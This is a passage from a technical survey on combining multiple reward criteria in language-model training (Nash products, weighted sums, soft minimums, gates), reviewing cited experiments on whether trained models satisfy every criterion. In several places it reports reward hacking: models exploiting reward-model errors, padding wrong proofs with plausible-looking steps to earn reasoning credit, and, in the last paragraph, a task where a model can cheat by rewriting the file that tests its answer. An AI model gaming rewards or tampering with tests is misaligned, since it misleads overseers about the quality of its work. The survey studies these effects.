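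Mandal and Gan also prove that the policy with the largest Nash product gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they would get under the policy that maximizes the lowest value. The argument supports a stronger statement. If π* has the largest product and π is any other policy, then

V1(π)/V1(π*) + V2(π)/V2(π*) + … + Vn(π)/Vn(π*) ≤ n.

Since no term is negative, no single ratio can exceed n, so each person gets at least 1/n of the most that any policy could give them. With two criteria instead of people, each criterion's average is at least half of its maximum. The guarantee covers only averages, so any number of individual outputs can still fail.

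### Do the axioms apply to criteria?

Pareto optimality carries over easily, because an answer that is better on one criterion and no worse on the others should rank higher, at least if the scores are right. The case for the other axioms is weaker.

Nash's symmetry axiom reflects the equal standing of the people bargaining, which criteria such as harmlessness and style don't have. Unlike the number of people in a bargain, the number of criteria is also the developer's choice, so splitting helpfulness into relevance and completeness gives it two factors in the product. Without symmetry, the other axioms also allow products with unequal exponents.

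Invariance to rescaling makes sense when combining people's utilities, because there is no common unit for comparing them. A developer has to compare criteria to decide how much helpfulness justifies a given risk of harm. Invariance is convenient when learned scores have arbitrary units, but with a baseline of zero it also brings the geometric mean's constant percentage trade-off, which is the same whether or not a score meets its pass mark.

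Independence is a reasonable requirement for ranking outputs, but an implementation can violate it. ByteDance's GMR-PO rescales each component by the lowest and highest scores in a group, so removing one poor slate can change the order of the others.

In bargaining between people, the disagreement point is what each person can get by walking away. Training has no exact counterpart. The nearest is the starting model's average score, which the developer has without any training. With Bradley–Terry scores, subtracting this baseline also cancels the unknown constant for each prompt, as long as both averages use the same prompts. But a gain over the starting model does not show that the result is acceptable. If 40% of the starting model's answers were dangerous, a model with 30% dangerous answers would count as an improvement.

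The convexity assumption matters most for single outputs. *Gap Detection* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searches for new answers to open-ended questions by multiplying an idea's relevance by its distance from existing answers. The paper notes that Nash's theorem would apply only if the achievable pairs of scores formed a convex set, and that making the set convex can add mixtures of scores that no single idea achieves. The theorem therefore does not show that a product is the right rule for one output.

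The average scores that policies can achieve form a convex set, because a policy can choose between outputs at random. Nash's argument therefore applies to the product of a policy's average scores. This random mixing also prevents the product from working as a logical AND.

### Averaging first or multiplying first

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with outputs that score (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.4, 0.4) on two criteria, and the pass mark is 0.3 on each. Only the third output passes. The Nash product with a baseline of zero is the product of the average scores, E[r1]·E[r2]. Multiplying each output's scores first and then averaging gives E[r1·r2].

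| Policy | Average scores | Product of averages | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The product of averages ranks the even mixture first, although every output in it fails a criterion. The average product ranks the third output first. If the policy gives the third output with probability c and splits the remaining probability evenly between the other two, the product of averages is (0.5 − 0.1c)², so adding any of the third output to the mixture lowers it.

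The same thing happens with outputs A, B and C from the earlier sections, where the Nash product is 4 for an even mixture of A and B and 2.25 for C.

A small change in the policy shows why. It changes the logarithm of the Nash product by

dV1/(V1 − d1) + dV2/(V2 − d2) + … + dVn/(Vn − dn),

which is the change in a weighted sum with weights 1/(V_i − d_i). The policy with the largest product therefore also maximizes the weighted sum that has these weights. As a result, it never uses an output that no weighted sum would select. If training maximizes the logarithm of the product minus a KL penalty, the ideal policy is the same as for that weighted sum with the same penalty. The Nash product chooses the weights automatically, which can prevent a policy from neglecting one criterion altogether, but it does not make output C reachable.

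For two criteria, the two orders of operation differ by the covariance of the scores:

E[r1·r2] = E[r1]·E[r2] + Cov(r1, r2).

The covariance is positive when outputs that score well on one criterion tend to score well on the other. In the even mixture it is −0.25, which cancels the product of averages. If the scores are 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the average product is the joint success rate. The product of averages multiplies the separate pass rates, so it is 0.25 both for a model that passes both tests on half its outputs and neither on the rest, and for a model that passes only the first test on half its outputs and only the second on the rest.

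High averages limit how often outputs can fail. If the product of two pass rates is N, the joint success rate is at least 2√N − 1. This lower bound is about 90% for N = 0.9 but zero for N = 0.25. The policy-level product is therefore informative about individual outputs only when nearly all of them pass each test.

The problem remains even if the policy is deterministic, because scores are also averaged over prompts. Suppose two prompts are equally common and both allow the three outputs above. A policy that always answers the first prompt with (1, 0) and the second with (0, 1) has a Nash product of 0.25, even though all of its answers fail.

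Researchers on multi-objective reinforcement learning call averaging first "scalarised expected returns" and applying the rule first "expected scalarised returns". *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives an example in which one policy has 50% higher averages on both objectives but a combined score of zero in every episode (a complete run of the task). According to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), averaging first is more common in that field, while applying the rule first is more common in game theory.

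The right order depends on who experiences the results. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that edits many videos a day and cares about average speed and power use. A patient who is treated once cares about that one outcome. A user who receives a single answer is more like the patient.

One task can raise concerns about both individual outcomes and their total or average. Mertens and colleagues describe three workers who divide three toxic jobs among themselves. The harm from a single day's exposure rises most steeply around a dose of 25, and the harm from a month's exposure around 400. The most skilled worker receives about 17.5 a day on the worst job, which is fairly safe for a day but adds up to 525 in 30 days. Rotating the job reduces that total but exposes the other two workers to daily doses of 28 and 56. A language model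 developer may similarly want every answer to be harmless while caring only about the average cost of producing answers. The developer should then apply a harmlessness rule to each output but can average the cost across outputs.

### Optimizing the two forms

If every component scores a finished answer, multiplying the scores before averaging gives an ordinary reward that PPO or GRPO can use directly. Multiplying is harder when rewards accumulate over many steps, because standard algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. A product of totals does not split this way, because the benefit of one more unit of reward depends on what the agent has already collected.

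Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) study this harder case in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They take the geometric mean of the totals in each episode and then average over episodes, so that a policy that is unfair in every episode does not count as fair. They prove that no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best policy unless P = NP. They prove this by turning the problem of dividing indivisible items into a task in which an agent hands out one item per step. This limit does not apply to the averages-first form when the model of the environment is known and small enough to list.

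Their algorithm, Welfare Q-Learning, estimates a vector of future rewards for every action. It adds the rewards collected so far to each vector and chooses the action whose total has the highest geometric mean. In one of their examples, one of n users, picked at random, receives a reward, and the agent then chooses one user to leave out of the next round. An agent that remembers who has already received a reward can give everyone one unit, for a geometric mean of 1. Without memory, the geometric mean is at most 1/n on average.

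In two simulated grid worlds, the algorithm achieved a higher geometric mean than the best weighted sum. In a taxi task, no choice of weights led the weighted-sum agent to serve every route. Fan, Peng and colleagues state that the values their algorithm learns are not guaranteed to be optimal. Their proof that these values converge also has a gap. It assumes that similar tables of estimates remain similar after an update, but a tiny change in the estimates can switch the preferred action from one worth (4, 1) to one worth (1, 4). The updated estimates then differ by much more than the original ones did.

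In *Reinforcement Learning for Joint Optimization of Multiple Rewards*, Agarwal and Aggarwal (2019) give an algorithm for maximizing any concave function of average rewards. They note that the best policy generally chooses actions at random. For example, if a scheduler can serve only one of two users at a time and always faces the same situation, any fixed choice leaves one user with nothing. The algorithm's shortfall from the best value shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T steps. This result assumes that the function's slope is bounded, which holds for a sum of logarithms only if every average stays above some positive level.

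Mandal and Gan measure the total shortfall over T episodes of H steps each, and find that it can grow exponentially with the number of people. Much of this growth comes from the scale of the product. Each person's value can be as large as H, so the product of n people's values can be as large as H^n. Dividing their upper bound on the shortfall by H^n removes the exponential factor.

### Learning from several groups

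Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, apply the Nash product to groups of people who disagree about which outputs are better. In their example, half the population assigns three outputs rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half assigns 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooling the data makes every comparison a tie, so a single reward model can't identify the middle output as a compromise. With a separate reward function for each group, the middle output has a Nash product of 0.25 and the other two have zero. The middle output is uniquely best only among policies that make no random choices, because an even mixture of the two extreme outputs also averages 0.5 for both groups and so has the same Nash product.

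The method first fits a reward function for every group, using features that the groups share. It then computes a range of plausible reward functions for each group and selects the policy with the highest Nash product under the least favorable combination. With M groups, n comparisons per group, d features and r shared dimensions, the shortfall from the best non-random policy is at most proportional to

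C*·√((r² + d·r²·log d/M + log(M/δ))/n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor C* is large when the comparisons contain little information about the outputs that the best policy would choose. Four times as many comparisons halve the bound, and a larger number of groups reduces the cost of learning the shared features.

The guarantee assumes that the Bradley–Terry model fits, and it depends on a constant that Zhong and colleagues add to every reward. They acknowledge that a different constant can select a different policy. The constant must be large enough to keep every possible reward positive, so no group's dissatisfaction can reduce the product to zero. They tested the method in a simulation with 24 groups, three prompts and nine outputs, without training a language model. The method came closer to the best Nash product than pooling the data did.

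Nash welfare can also combine people's opinions of a single output. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, define it as the average logarithm of people's utilities for one response, which requires every utility to be positive. They show that one comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility, but not to measure how unequal the utilities are. In their model, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences. Preference datasets often omit annotators' identities, so a developer can't tell which comparisons came from the same person and may be unable to compute Nash welfare over people from them.

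Averaging each score over the policy's responses before multiplying is easier to defend when the scores represent different people than when they represent different criteria. If two groups want different answers to a recurring question, giving each its preferred answer half the time is a recognizable compromise. But alternating between dangerous answers and useless ones is not a recognizable compromise between safety and usefulness.

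### The projection method

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, combine criteria within each group and can then combine the groups. Their rule is a weighted power mean of order 1 or less. In the introduction they apply it to the scores of each output, but in the objective they optimize, they apply it to a policy's average scores after subtracting a KL penalty from each. The two versions agree when the rule is a weighted sum (order 1) but can differ at lower orders.

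The developer sets a target level c, which defines a target set of all average scores whose power mean is at least c. The algorithm then repeats these steps:

1. Find the best policy for a weighted sum of the criteria.
2. Estimate that policy's average scores and combine them with those from earlier rounds.
3. Find the nearest point in the target set.
4. Use the direction to that point as the next set of weights.

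The result is a mixture of the policies from all rounds. When several groups have different target sets, the algorithm can aim for the region where the sets overlap. Over T rounds, the extra distance to the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from errors in the learned rewards. The practical version averages the weights instead of the policies. It combines models already trained on each criterion, so changing the weights requires no further training.

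Xiong and Singh tested this version on Llama 2 7B with reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor. With a power mean of order 0.5, it came closest to the target in nine of ten settings. For harmlessness and helpfulness with equal weights, its distance was 0.015, compared with 0.078 and 0.103 for two methods based on weighted sums. Training on the power mean of each output's scores did much worse, at 1.314, but that baseline replaced negative scores with zero, which may have removed much of the training signal. The distance also favors the new method because it depends only on average scores. It does not measure which model produced more answers that were both harmless and helpful.

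The version that maximizes the lowest average achieved a higher lowest average than an earlier max-min method for harmlessness and helpfulness (0.034 against −0.135) but a lower one for harmlessness and humor (1.097 against 1.146). The experiments did not include order zero, which is the Nash product.

### Other methods named after Nash

Nash learning from human feedback uses the Nash equilibrium rather than a product of gains over a baseline. Zhong and colleagues describe it as a two-player preference game in which each player is a policy, and its payoff is the probability that a judge prefers its output to the other player's. At equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its policy, so no rival can beat the resulting policy more than half the time. The method needs no reward scores and can handle cyclic preferences. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins,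 the equilibrium policy chooses each output a third of the time.

Bargaining and equilibrium are related in theory. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) explained that the solution to a cooperative game can be derived either from axioms or by modeling the negotiation as a non-cooperative game. But a method that finds an equilibrium between policies does not necessarily balance helpfulness against harmlessness.

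Nash-MTL, a method from 2022 for training one network on several tasks, does use the bargaining solution, but applies it to each training step. If g_i is the direction in which a small change to the network would improve task i fastest, the method looks for an update Δ of limited length that maximizes

(g1·Δ)·(g2·Δ)·…·(gn·Δ).

Each factor is one task's approximate improvement from the update, and the disagreement point is no update. Two tasks with perpendicular gradients contribute equally to the update, even if one g_i is ten times as long as the other. This prevents a task with large gradients from dominating a step. The method does not maximize the product of the final average scores. It also does not require any single output to meet every criterion, because each task's improvement is an average over many examples.

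## Whether trained models meet every criterion

An aggregation rule can rank outputs correctly in theory and still not produce a model whose answers meet every criterion, because training uses learned scores on thousands of prompts and the optimizer stops short of the ideal solution. The evidence therefore has to come from the outputs of trained models.

### Testing for AND behavior

Two results would show that an aggregation rule behaves as a logical AND in training. The first is that a larger share of outputs meets every criterion than with a weighted sum at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The second is that fewer outputs score high on one criterion and low on another.

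The KL divergences have to match because a model that has moved further from its starting point usually scores higher on everything, at least at first. The log-sigmoid sum needs a weaker penalty to move the model equally far, so using the same penalty strength γ for both rules does not make the divergences match. Wang and colleagues used values of γ from 0.06 to 0.21 for weighted sums, mostly well above the values they used for the log-sigmoid sum.

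A higher average win rate does not show that a model meets every criterion in the same answer. Suppose a trained model beats a threshold on helpfulness in 75% of its answers and on harmlessness in 75%. It could beat both thresholds in anywhere from 50% to 75% of its answers, depending on how often the failures coincide. An overall judgment of which of two answers is better is even less informative, because the judge may let a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another.

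### Helpfulness and harmlessness together

The joint experiment by Wang and colleagues comes close to this test. They started by fine-tuning PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, on the preferred answers in Anthropic's helpfulness data. They built the two reward models from the 220-million-parameter T5-base, using half of 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and half of 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. A much larger model, T5-XXL, was trained on the same data and served as the judge. Training never optimized the judge's scores, so they could be used to detect outputs that merely exploited the smaller models.

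An output counted as a success if the judge scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. The baseline was the best of nine weighted sums of the raw scores, which gave helpfulness a weight of 0.5 for best-of-n sampling and 0.6 for PPO. The paper's appendix lists PPO penalty settings for only three of the weights (0.5, 0.6 and 0.7). The PPO runs lasted 20,000 steps. Their prompts came only from the helpfulness data, because the two goals conflict and researchers at Anthropic had needed extra helpfulness prompts in earlier work.

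The log-sigmoid sum had a higher joint success rate with both best-of-n and PPO. Wang and colleagues varied n from 1 to 191 for best-of-n and trained 14 models with PPO at different penalty strengths. With PPO, the advantage appeared at every level of KL divergence. They report no repeated runs for these comparisons, but a consistent gap across many separately trained models is stronger evidence than a gap between one pair. The weighted-sum models usually lost on either helpfulness or harmlessness.

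Wang and colleagues credit the gains at low KL mainly to the AND effect. Their transform also discourages models from exploiting errors in the reward scores. This alone could raise joint success, but a model at low KL has barely moved from its starting point and has had little opportunity to exploit those errors. At high KL, the weighted-sum models decline, so the two effects are hard to separate.

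When Wang and colleagues trained on one criterion at a time, with nothing to combine, the transformed reward also did better at every KL level. The PPO results alone therefore do not show how much of the low-KL gain in the joint runs comes from combining the criteria. Some of it may come from the transform's other effect, which is to shift effort toward improving poor outputs.

Best-of-n provides cleaner evidence because an increasing transform of a single score never changes which output ranks first for a prompt, so any gain with two scores must come from how the rule combines them. Its KL divergence is also much lower, at about 4.3 for n = 191 by the usual formula, compared with about 14 for the PPO models whose score distributions Wang and colleagues plotted. However, a raw sum tends to select outputs with an extreme score on one criterion, and extreme scores are more likely to contain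 a large error. The log-sigmoid sum gives such scores little extra credit, so part of its advantage may be protection against errors even with best-of-n.

The joint score plots show the second sign of AND behavior. Each plot has helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other, with the starting model's median at zero and darker shading where outputs are more common. Outputs cluster where the two scores are similar under the log-sigmoid sum, whereas under the weighted sum one score is often much higher than the other. This holds for both best-of-191 and PPO. The plots for the two methods otherwise look quite different, because best-of-n can only choose among outputs the starting model already writes, in which the two scores are negatively correlated, while PPO can change what the model writes. Wang and colleagues judge balance from the plots without quantifying it, so the size of the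 effect is unclear.

The median thresholds make success fairly easy. Half of the starting model's outputs exceed the median on each criterion. If the two scores were independent, 25% of outputs would exceed both medians, and if they were normally distributed with a correlation of −0.5, about 17% would. At 17%, the chance that at least one output passes both thresholds is 84% with ten outputs and almost 100% with 191. On a prompt like this, a failure at large n therefore comes from the aggregation rule or errors in the scores, not from a shortage of good candidates.

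The success thresholds also match the reward. For best-of-n, the reference scores in the log-sigmoid sum estimate the same medians, though for the smaller models' scores. The log-sigmoid sum therefore gives less credit for gains above the thresholds, while the weighted sum does not take the thresholds into account. This does not make the comparison unfair, because such a rule is partly meant to set a standard, but it does not show whether the advantage would hold under a stricter standard, such as the 85th percentile on both criteria. The result also depends on a single judge, which learned from the same comparisons as the reward models and may share their mistakes.

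### Seven rules with indistinguishable results

Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, found no such advantage. The method, MORLAIF, trains a separate preference model for each principle, using GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices between pairs of answers as labels. The paper gives the number of principles as 12 but lists 13: helpfulness, ethicality, factuality, toxicity, sycophancy, empathy, relevance, context, bias, understandability, repetitiveness, detail and conciseness. Williams compared seven ways to combine the models' scores.

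| Rule | Reward for an output |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Sum of the scores, with weights fitted to human preferences |
| Minimum | Lowest score |
| Soft minimum | Average of the scores, with larger weights on lower scores |
| Variance penalty | Mean of the scores minus a multiple of their variance |
| Lower quantile | Score one third of the way up from the lowest |
| Median | Middle score |
| Geometric mean | n-th root of the product of the scores |

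Williams first used each rule except the variance penalty to predict which of two answers people had preferred in Anthropic's data. These rules all did better than a single preference model and performed about equally well. Williams then trained GPT-2-medium, a small model from 2019, with PPO under the different rules and asked GPT-4-Turbo which model's answers were better. Every rule beat the single preference model by a wide margin, but the differences between rules could not be distinguished from noise. Williams notes that Michiel Bakker and colleagues had found something similar in 2022 with rules for combining different people's preferences.

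Correlation between the principles is one likely reason. If one answer is better than another on every criterion, any increasing rule ranks it first, so rules can disagree only about pairs with mixed results. For two criteria whose score differences are normally distributed with correlation ρ, the share of pairs with mixed results is arccos(ρ)/π, which is 20% when ρ is 0.8, 50% when ρ is 0 and 67% when ρ is −0.5. Some of Williams's principles were fairly strongly correlated. Mixed results are more common with 13 principles, but if each score is mostly a noisy estimate of one general quality, then the mean, the median and the lower quantile all estimate that quality. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in Wang and colleagues' starting model, so the choice of rule could matter more there.

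Weak scores are another likely reason. In the comparison of trained models, the preference models were typically as small as the GPT-2-medium model being trained. The lowest of 13 noisy scores often belongs to the principle with the largest error, so a rule that focuses on that score may lose as much from noise as it gains from strictness. The formulas also use no reference scores, so an arbitrary zero point can affect the geometric mean, and differences between the zero points can decide which score is lowest. Two of the rules can reduce the reward when an answer improves. With a variance penalty of strength λ, raising a score already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean lowers the total, and this version of the soft minimum has a similar problem.

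The most important limitation is that both of Williams's measures capture which answer is better overall, not whether an answer meets every principle. This can penalize a rule for being strict. Sycophancy was the only principle with a negative weight in the fitted sum, which means that people had tended to prefer the more sycophantic answers. A model that never flattered its users might therefore meet more of the principles and still score worse. Williams also collected more than 4,000 human judgments for each of two comparisons, but these tested only the weighted sum against a single preference model. The null result shows that the choice of rule made little difference to overall preference in a small model, but not whether the rules differed in how many answers met all the principles.

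### A soft minimum on medical checklists

Montero and colleagues later used larger models and repeated each training run with five random seeds. They trained Qwen2.5 models on 20,000 medical prompts, each with a checklist of 5 to 17 criteria that GPT-4o-mini marked as met or not met. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with its own checklists. The soft minimum and three of the other rules combine scores that GDPO first normalizes separately within each group. The table shows the average score at each run's best checkpoint.

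| Reward | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of raw scores | 0.179 | 0.213 | 0.232 |
| Mean of normalized scores (GDPO) | 0.178 | 0.192 | 0.207 |
| Mean minus variance penalty | 0.172 | 0.215 | 0.222 |
| Soft minimum | 0.180 | 0.214 | 0.254 |
| Minimum | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.243 |
| One overall grade from the judge | 0.167 | 0.196 | 0.242 |

The soft minimum's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. At 14 billion parameters, the soft minimum beat GDPO by 0.047. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.017 and 0.032, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But the weighted sum of raw scores almost matched the soft minimum at the two smaller sizes, and a single overall grade came within 0.012 of it at the largest.

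GDPO scores lower partly because its normalization removes the criteria's weights. The checklists give essential criteria more weight than optional ones, but dividing a pass-or-fail score by its standard deviation cancels its weight. When Montero and colleagues applied the weights after normalization instead, GDPO's best score in a single 7B run rose from 0.198 to 0.213, compared with 0.230 for the soft minimum. Restoring the weights closed about half of the gap without any curvature in the aggregation.

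In single 7B runs, the score did not rise steadily as the soft minimum moved closer to the true minimum, as it should have if stricter rules were consistently better. With the parameter k fixed at 0.5, 1, 2, 5 and 10, the best scores were 0.171, 0.194, 0.225, 0.241 and 0.202. Montero and colleagues chose their schedule for k using such runs on HealthBench itself, which makes the 7B results somewhat optimistic. They used the same schedule for the 14B model, so the 14B result is a better test.

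There is also some evidence about balance across criteria. At 7B, the GDPO models averaged 43.1% on communication quality but only 12.3% on completeness. In a comparison of single runs, the soft minimum raised completeness, accuracy and awareness of context, but somewhat lowered communication quality and instruction following. One would expect this shift from a rule that gives the weakest criteria more influence. But averages can become more even without individual answers becoming more balanced, and HealthBench's overall score is itself an average, so strong results on some criteria can offset weak results on others.

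With only two rewards, one for calling the right software tools and one for using the right format, a 1.5B model learned the format faster with the soft minimum than with GDPO, and kept its correctness. GDPO leveled off before reaching full compliance with the format. But after training, the two methods scored about the same on a standard test of tool use. Both scored 71.9% with the 1.5B model, and with a 3B model the soft minimum scored 80.4% and GDPO 80.7%. C-MORAL, the experiment on editing molecules, remains the more direct evidence for non-linear rules because it counted molecules that met every requirement, though only for the best of 20 candidates.

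### Removing correlations first

If correlated criteria hide the differences between rules, one response is to remove the correlations before combining the scores. In *GEOMA*, a paper listed by the machine learning conference ICLR, Gupta, Srivastava and colleagues do this with covariance sphering, which multiplies the vector of scores by a matrix chosen so that the new coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They then combine the coordinates by Nash welfare or a soft minimum. They argue that GDPO puts each score on the same scale but counts overlapping criteria twice because it ignores how the scores relate.

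On mathematical reasoning, GEOMA's accuracy was 1.5% higher on average than GDPO's, with 1.5 times the token efficiency. It also did better on tool calling. These figures are averages and don't measure how often a response met every criterion at once. Because the comparison tested the whole method against GDPO, it also can't show whether the sphering or the curved rule was responsible for the gains.

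Sphering can also work against a logical AND, because each new coordinate mixes the original criteria. Take two criteria with a correlation of −0.8, measured in standard deviations from their means. In the common symmetric form of sphering, the coordinates are

- z1 = 1.49·r1 + 0.75·r2
- z2 = 0.75·r1 + 1.49·r2.

An output that scores (2, −0.5) is below average on the second criterion, but its new coordinates are (2.61, 0.75). An output that scores (0.2, 0.2) is above average on both, and its new coordinates are (0.45, 0.45). The second output has the higher minimum in the original scores, but the first has the higher minimum in the new coordinates. The first output's high score on one criterion has made up for its low score on the other before the minimum is taken. Whether this happens in GEOMA depends on the form of sphering and on the correlations in its data.

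### When one objective declines

A joint success rate can't exceed the pass rate on the hardest criterion, so an aggregation rule also fails if training lets that criterion decline. Lu and Jiang, who first posted their study in February 2026, call this cross-objective interference. They count interference when an objective falls from its peak by more than a noise margin and 15% of its range while another objective improves. They found it in 19 of 30 training runs on mathematics problems, which covered ten methods and three small models. Eighteen of the 19 were on the two Qwen2.5 models, and accuracy was the objective that fell every time.

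The methods included smooth Tchebycheff scalarization, which concentrates on the objective furthest from its ideal value, and Nash-MTL. On both Qwen2.5 models, accuracy under each fell at least 10 percentage points from its peak. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, training with the Tchebycheff rule still ended at an accuracy of about 0.44, compared with about 0.36 for the weighted sum, but the answers were several times as long.

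Under the weighted sum, accuracy on the same model fell from its peak but still ended 0.34 above its starting value. It finished at 0.359, compared with 0.535 when training on accuracy alone. Early in training the two runs had been close, at 0.47 and 0.51 respectively, so most of the difference appeared later. In a summarization task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the source, but their coverage of it fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

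Lu and Jiang's covariance law describes a single small training step. If R is the aggregated reward and η the step size, the average of component m changes by approximately

η·Cov(r_m, R),

where the covariance is taken over outputs to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts. The law holds for any bounded score, so it also applies to a score that is 1 when an output passes every criterion and 0 otherwise. The average of that score is the joint success rate.

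Outputs A, B and C show how differently the two kinds of average can behave. The table gives the covariances when the three are equally likely.

| Rule | Covariance with each component | Covariance with joint success |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | +0.06 | −0.11 |
| Log-sigmoid sum | −0.19 | +0.38 |

A small training step on the weighted sum raises both average scores but makes acceptable answers rarer, while a small step on the log-sigmoid sum lowers both averages and makes acceptable answers more common. Researchers who tracked only average scores would therefore prefer the weighted sum and might count the log-sigmoid sum as a failure.

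Lu and Jiang also propose COVER, which raises an objective's weight when its covariance falls below a target. At the highest target they tried, COVER raised final accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base from 0.358 to 0.435 but reduced the conciseness score from 0.959 to 0.859. COVER did not prevent the collapse in summarization, and because it still trains on a weighted sum, it can't make C rank first either.

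Whether training improves every criterion depends on the model as well as the aggregation rule. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B for helpfulness and safety. Three existing methods, which combine the rewards or their advantages, scored almost the same, averaging 5.11 to 5.17 for usefulness and 6.41 to 6.46 for harmlessness. Their own method, which computes a separate gradient for each reward and adjusts the two before adding them, averaged 5.59 and 6.90. Lu and Jiang found that similar methods did not prevent interference on Qwen2.5, but they found little interference on Qwen3 models. Fang and colleagues report only averages for each criterion, so their results don't show how much more often responses met both.

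Separate pass rates are occasionally enough to closely estimate how often a model meets every criterion at once. In the GDPO experiments, Liu and colleagues trained models to solve math problems in at most 4,000 tokens and reported accuracy and length violations separately. The share of answers that are both correct and short enough must lie between the accuracy minus the violation rate and the lower of the two pass rates. For DeepSeek-R1-7B on AIME, a competition for strong high school students, these bounds give narrow ranges after training.

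| Training | Accuracy | Over the limit | Correct and within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4% | 85.6% | 0 to 14.4% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 48.1% to 50.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 52.9% to 53.1% |

Both methods add the two rewards, and joint success more than tripled under each. A large rise in joint success is therefore evidence of an AND-like rule only if it exceeds what a weighted sum achieves. Here the two criteria were compatible enough for a sum to work, though accuracy fell somewhat.

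The weights had little influence on this result. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length for the 7B model from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5, the violation rate on AIME changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It clearly rose only at 0.25. In the training curves for a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first. When one criterion is much easier than the other, the model tends to satisfy the easier one first, almost regardless of its weight.

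## Gates, and the cheapest way to satisfy two criteria

If a model learns the easier criterion first almost regardless of its weight, a developer can use a gate to make credit for that criterion conditional. A gate is a factor, usually correctness, that removes all credit for the other criteria when it is zero. A brief answer then gets the brevity bonus only if it is also correct.

### How a gate differs from an AND

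The difference is easiest to see with binary scores. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, and let a be 1 if the answer is brief and 0 if it isn't.

| Outcome | Equal sum, (c + a)/2 | AND, c·a | Gate, c·(1 + a)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brief only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An AND gives a reward only when an output is both correct and brief, whereas a gate also rewards an output that is correct but not brief. The gate is a case of Keeney and Raiffa's multiplicative utility in which the constant for brevity is zero, so brevity without correctness gets no reward.

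For binary scores, the product and the minimum are the same, since each is 1 when both scores are 1 and 0 otherwise. Curving the scores before adding them still gives a constant plus a weighted sum of c and a, because the transform f takes only two values, f(0) and f(1). Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, point out that when both binary scores go through the same log-sigmoid, GRPO computes exactly the same advantages as it would from the plain sum. The log-sigmoid sum, which Wang and colleagues describe as a logical AND, therefore does not act as one for pass-or-fail scores.

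All outputs that fail a gate get the same score. If correctness is the gate and harmlessness the bonus, a wrong and dangerous answer earns the same zero as a wrong and harmless one. A criterion that matters for every output should therefore be the gate, or have a separate penalty that applies even to outputs that fail the gate.

### Products against sums in training

*SAIL-RL* (Shu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The reward multiplies three scores: whether the model chose correctly between reasoning at length and answering directly, how sound its reasoning was, and whether its answer was right. This product carries 90% of the weight and a format score carries the rest, so a lucky guess on a hard problem earns almost nothing.

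On MathVision, a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, the model trained on the product scored 49.4 and the one trained on an equally weighted sum scored 46.1. The product also did better on LogicVista (63.8 to 60.7) and MMMU (66.1 to 63.8). A model trained on the answer score alone got 47.3 on MathVision and 61.4 on LogicVista, slightly better than the sum on both. Shu and colleagues explain that under a sum the model can make up for poor reasoning with a correct answer. The reverse seems to explain the lower accuracy better, because a wrong answer with good reasoning scores can still earn two thirds of the reward. Shu and colleagues report only one result per setting, and the benchmarks measure correct answers, not how often all three conditions hold at once.

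*H2R* (Tu, Li and Wen, 2026) tested gates on mathematics problems that mostly ask for a proof. A judge model decides whether a solution is correct and rates its reasoning p from 1 to 5. A correct solution earns 0.6 + 0.4·min(1, p/4), which is between 0.7 and 1, and a wrong one earns zero. Accuracy was 45.65% with this hard gate, 41.30% with a soft gate that left some credit for wrong solutions, and 39.13% with a plain linear combination. The test set has only 46 problems, so the three models solved 21, 19 and 18, and the hard gate's 6.5-point lead over the linear combination amounts to three problems.

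The data on wrong solutions are more informative. Without a gate, 34.2% of these solutions still got a reasoning score of 3 or more. The problem usually states the claim to prove, so a model can copy the conclusion and add invalid steps that look like a proof.

The advantage of a product also depends on the task. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply a correctness score by D, a discriminator's estimated probability that an answer is a demonstration rather than the model's own output. The discriminator is a second model trained alongside the first. The product and the sum performed about equally well when they trained a model to fix bugs in programs, but very differently on Countdown-Code, an arithmetic task in which the model can cheat by rewriting the file that tests its answer.

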